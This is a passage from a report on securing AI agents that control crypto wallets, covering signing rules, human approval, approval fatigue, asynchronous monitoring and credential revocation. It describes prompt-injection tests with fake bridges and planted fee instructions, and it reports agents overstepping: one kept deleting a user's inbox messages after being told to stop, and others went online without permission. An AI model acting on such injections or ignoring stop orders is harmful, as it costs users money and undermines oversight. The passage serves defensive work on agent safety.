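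In a smaller comparison, Ghosh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review proposed transactions. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks both with and without simulation results. The simulations helped it recognise a fake exchange but made it more likely to approve a contract whose owner later replaced the code. It approved two of five such cases without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation ran before the code changed and looked harmless.

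Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a language model operated the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each attempted the same ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. When a price-quoting tool returned an instruction to pay an extra fee, Opus made the trade without paying it, and Haiku declined the whole task. Opus also refused to claim a fraudulent token giveaway or transfer ownership of a contract. Haiku reported trying both, but a safety filter in its runtime blocked the attempts before they reached the signing system.

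Both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves funds between blockchains), which the false documentation made look legitimate. Proof-Gated Signing refused the deposit, and the allowlist would have too. Proof-Gated Signing refused because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back immediately, not because it identified the bridge as fake. It would refuse a deposit to a real bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had added a rule for that bridge.

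These episodes are weak evidence of how often models resist such attacks. Ghosh tested each model only once on each planted instruction, both models came from Anthropic, and Ghosh had told them truthfully that the blockchain was a research testbed, which may have made them more cautious. The fake bridge is still a useful case because both models, including the more capable one, proposed the deposit, and a rule outside the models stopped it.

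### The rules applied to the $10,000 wallet

The table shows what the price-data agent could still do if the developer adopted only one rule at a time.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| A separate wallet with $200 | Loss of the other $9,800 | Sending all $200 to a stranger, and again after each refill |
| $50 per payment | A single transfer of $10,000 | 200 payments of $50 to a stranger |
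| $100 per week | Emptying the wallet quickly | $100 a week to a stranger until somebody notices |
| Payments only to the supplier | Transfers to anyone else | Spending $10,000 on unwanted data |
| Calls only to approved contracts | Calls to an attacker's contract | A harmful call to an approved exchange, such as a trade at a terrible price |
| Exact approvals only | Later withdrawals beyond the approved amount | An ordinary transfer of $10,000 |
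| Simulation before signing | Transactions whose predicted result breaks the rules | A loss caused by a change after the check |
| A second signature | Payments that the other signer rejects | Anything the other signer approves by mistake |
| Proof-Gated Signing | Trades that lose more than the policy allows, even after state drift | Repeated small losses up to the session budget, and unnecessary payments to approved recipients |

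The developer doesn't need all of these. The separate wallet should come first because it limits the loss even if the signing service has a flaw. The service can then permit only USDC transfers to the supplier, with the $50 and $100 caps. If the developer supplies the ether for fees by hand, the agent has no reason to call an exchange or grant approvals, and the service can refuse both. The agent could still waste $200 on unwanted data. It could also waste the ether by offering very high transaction fees, unless the service caps those too. To steal the USDC, an attacker would have to control the supplier's address or defeat the signing service.

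## Human approval, monitoring and revocation

A signing service can refuse a payment automatically, but it can't evaluate a request that its rules don't cover, such as paying a new supplier. It also won't detect an agent wasting money within its limits. The developer has to handle these cases, and can step in before, during or after an action.

Before an action, the software can wait for somebody's approval, and a refusal prevents any loss from that action. During an action, the developer can interrupt the agent, which helps if the action is slow, such as deleting thousands of files. Afterwards, the developer can only find out what happened, repair what they can and revoke permissions to prevent a repeat.

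A person has almost no time to interrupt a crypto payment, and interruption can fail with slower actions too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore shut down the runtime or cut off the agent's access, rather than send the model another message.

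### What an approval request has to show

Many approval requests show only the command the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with users' files, and found 31 in which the requests gave users too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

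A useful request describes what the action will do. If the price-data agent wants to make a payment, the developer needs to see:

- **Recipient:** the full address, the name the developer has given it, and whether the wallet has paid it before.
- **Amount:** the token, its value in dollars and what remains of the budget. "53 million LOBSTAR" means little to most people, but "$250,000" might have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift.
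- **Destination:** the network and, if the agent is calling a contract, which contract it is and who receives the proceeds.
- **Reason:** what the payment is for, such as this week's price data.

The signing service should work out the recipient, amount and destination from the transaction itself, because a manipulated agent might describe a theft as an invoice payment. The reason for the transaction has to come from the agent, so it is the least reliable part of the request. It can be wrong even when the agent is honest, as with the fake bridge in Ghosh's test.

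The answers available to the user also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let the user edit an action before approving it, so the developer could reduce a payment from $500 to $50. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to spend from one stranger's wallet might try another stranger's.

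### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a request gives them something substantial to consider.

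To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated alternative. But the decline over a session fits what developers say about themselves. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were judging themselves.

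Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The third group received fewer approval requests on average than the first (10.9 instead of 18.0), but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

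The rules had little effect because participants mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules) over "allow" or "never". A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the signing service should refuse without asking when the developer already knows the answer is no.

Fatigue may also affect the developer's inspection of the agent's code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code could explain some of this, because they had no direct measure of code quality.

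### Asking only about exceptions

A sandbox can remove many approval requests because commands inside it can run without a person's permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

NVIDIA recommends separate approval for every action that would break the sandbox's isolation, such as a new network connection, and says that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". This makes sense because a developer who lets the agent download a file from a site hasn't considered what it might upload there an hour later. In the Docker Sandboxes flaw, an old approval still applied after the destination had changed.

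One objection to human approval is that it makes agents too slow. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that checking everything defeats the purpose, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for one answer. Impatient users may also switch the checks off, leaving them with less protection than a looser rule would give. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

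Some users may be replacing approval with supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervision can work for code, which the developer can usually restore, but interrupting the agent after it has made a payment does not reverse the payment.

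NVIDIA's approach is to keep exceptions rare. The agent can work freely in its project folder and perform a few listed operations outside it. The most dangerous actions, such as changing the agent's own configuration files, stay forbidden even with the user's approval. Anthropic also favours fixed limits on files, network access and execution over relying solely on approval requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

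With limits like these, the objection is weak for the price-data agent. It makes small payments to one approved supplier, and the signing service can sign these without human approval. New recipients should be rare, and waiting a few hours for approval does little harm. The objection is much stronger for online research, where the agent may need a new site every few minutes. The separate research sandbox suggested earlier suits that work better than constant approval requests.

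### Automated checks and asynchronous monitoring

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to check actions before they happen. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining their reviews with the model's checks would have raised the rate to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The same caution should apply to payments, since a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands is not enough protection for a wallet without a spending cap.

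A check before each action also makes the agent wait. Asynchronous monitoring avoids this by reviewing actions while the agent continues working. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the model's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation if it finds that the model may have misread the user's instructions.

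OpenAI states several limits:

- **Timing:** the action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.
- **Accuracy:** the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.
- **Coverage:** automatic stopping works only when the application uses certain features that preserve a conversation's context. Other requests through OpenAI's Responses interface can trigger alerts but not a stop, and the system doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface at all.
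- **Confirmation:** an alert can confirm that OpenAI registered a block, but not that the agent's actions stopped.

OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. When the monitor stops a conversation, the developer's application must stop acting and must not retry automatically. The developer should also set the alert to suspend the signing service, which could otherwise process requests it has already received.

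Monitoring can be quick, but somebody still has to respond to the alerts. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents rates each interaction within 30 minutes of completion. Before the Hugging Face breach, however, staff on call let the test continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission a month earlier. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators check both whether a monitor detects harmful behaviour and whether staff escalate and review its warnings.

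### The cost of delay

How much a late response costs depends on the wallet's limits. Suppose the developer leaves the $10,000 in the agent's wallet with a rolling cap of $50 a day, and the agent starts sending the full $50 to a stranger every day. If the developer discovers this after *D* days, the earlier formula for a capped wallet gives a maximum loss in dollars of

*L = min(10,000, 50 × D)*

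OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its model had spent a stranger's test ether, going by the dates in Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. At $50 a day, the same delay here would allow a loss of $4,550. The last column shows the effect of moving only $200 into a separate wallet.

| Discovery | $10,000 wallet, no cap | $10,000 wallet, $50 a day | $200 wallet, $50 a day |
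|---|---|---|---|
| Within one day | $10,000 | $50 | $50 |
| After 7 days | $10,000 | $350 | $200 |
| After 91 days | $10,000 | $4,550 | $200 |
| After 200 days | $10,000 | $10,000 | $200 |

Without a cap, one transaction can take the whole $10,000, so discovering it an hour later prevents none of the loss. With the cap, checking the wallet's payments weekly reduces the maximum loss from $4,550 to $350.

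The loss could be larger than these figures if there are fees, deposits or outstanding token approvals, or if the developer does not stop the payments as soon as they discover the problem.

### Revoking each credential

Stopping the agent doesn't stop someone who has copied its credentials. The developer has to end each permission separately:

| Permission | How to end it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
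| Repository token or API key | Cancel it at the service | Changes already made, including any new credentials a thief created |
| Short-lived token | Stop renewals and, if the service allows it, cancel the current token | Access until the token expires |
| Access to a signing service | Cancel the agent's login to the service | Payments already signed but not yet sent |
| Limited key to a smart-contract account | Remove it with the owner's key | Access until the network confirms the removal |
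| Token approval | Set the allowance to zero | Withdrawals made before the network confirms the change |
| Ordinary wallet key | Nobody can cancel it, so move the funds to a new wallet | Anything left behind or sent to the old address later |

If a thief has copied an ordinary wallet key, the developer has to move the money before the thief does. The developer should prepare the new wallet in advance, with a new recovery phrase in case the thief also has the old one. If the thief has already taken the ether needed for the transfer fee, the developer has to send more, and the thief may take that too.

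A signing service usually makes this race unnecessary. If the agent misbehaves but the key has never left the service, the developer can cancel the agent's access and leave the money where it is.

### Shutdown switches for contracts

Moving funds out of a wallet doesn't stop a contract that the agent has already deployed. Marino and Juels therefore propose that researchers explore shutdown switches for such contracts, reversible transactions, and wallets that require a human signature. A shutdown switch is a function in the contract's code that lets an authorised account pause the contract or permanently stop it from running. The developer generally has to include this function before deployment.

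A switch that pauses the contract would help most with mistakes. If the trading app's contract reached the real network with a flaw, the developer could stop new deposits while working on a replacement. But the switch can't recover money already lost, and someone has to notice the problem before using it. Its key is also another credential to protect, because a thief could use it to shut down a working contract and perhaps trap users' money. The key has to stay outside the agent's sandbox, and the contract should let users withdraw funds while it is paused.

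Critics can also object that a switch undermines the reason for using a smart contract, since users have to trust whoever controls the switch. Marino and Juels recognise that excessive controls could lose them the blockchain community's support, so they would limit these measures to AI agents. But they also warn that observers may be unable to tell which contracts agents have created, and a network can't require switches only in agents' contracts if it can't identify those contracts.

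A rule requiring switches is therefore more practical for developers who control their agents' deployments. The signing service could refuse to deploy any contract on the real network unless the contract's code, including the switch, matches a version the developer has reviewed. An agent with its own funds and another route to the network could still deploy a harmful contract, which is the case that worries Marino and Juels most. The trading app's agent doesn't need a switch while it deploys only to Sepolia, where a faulty contract puts no real money at risk.
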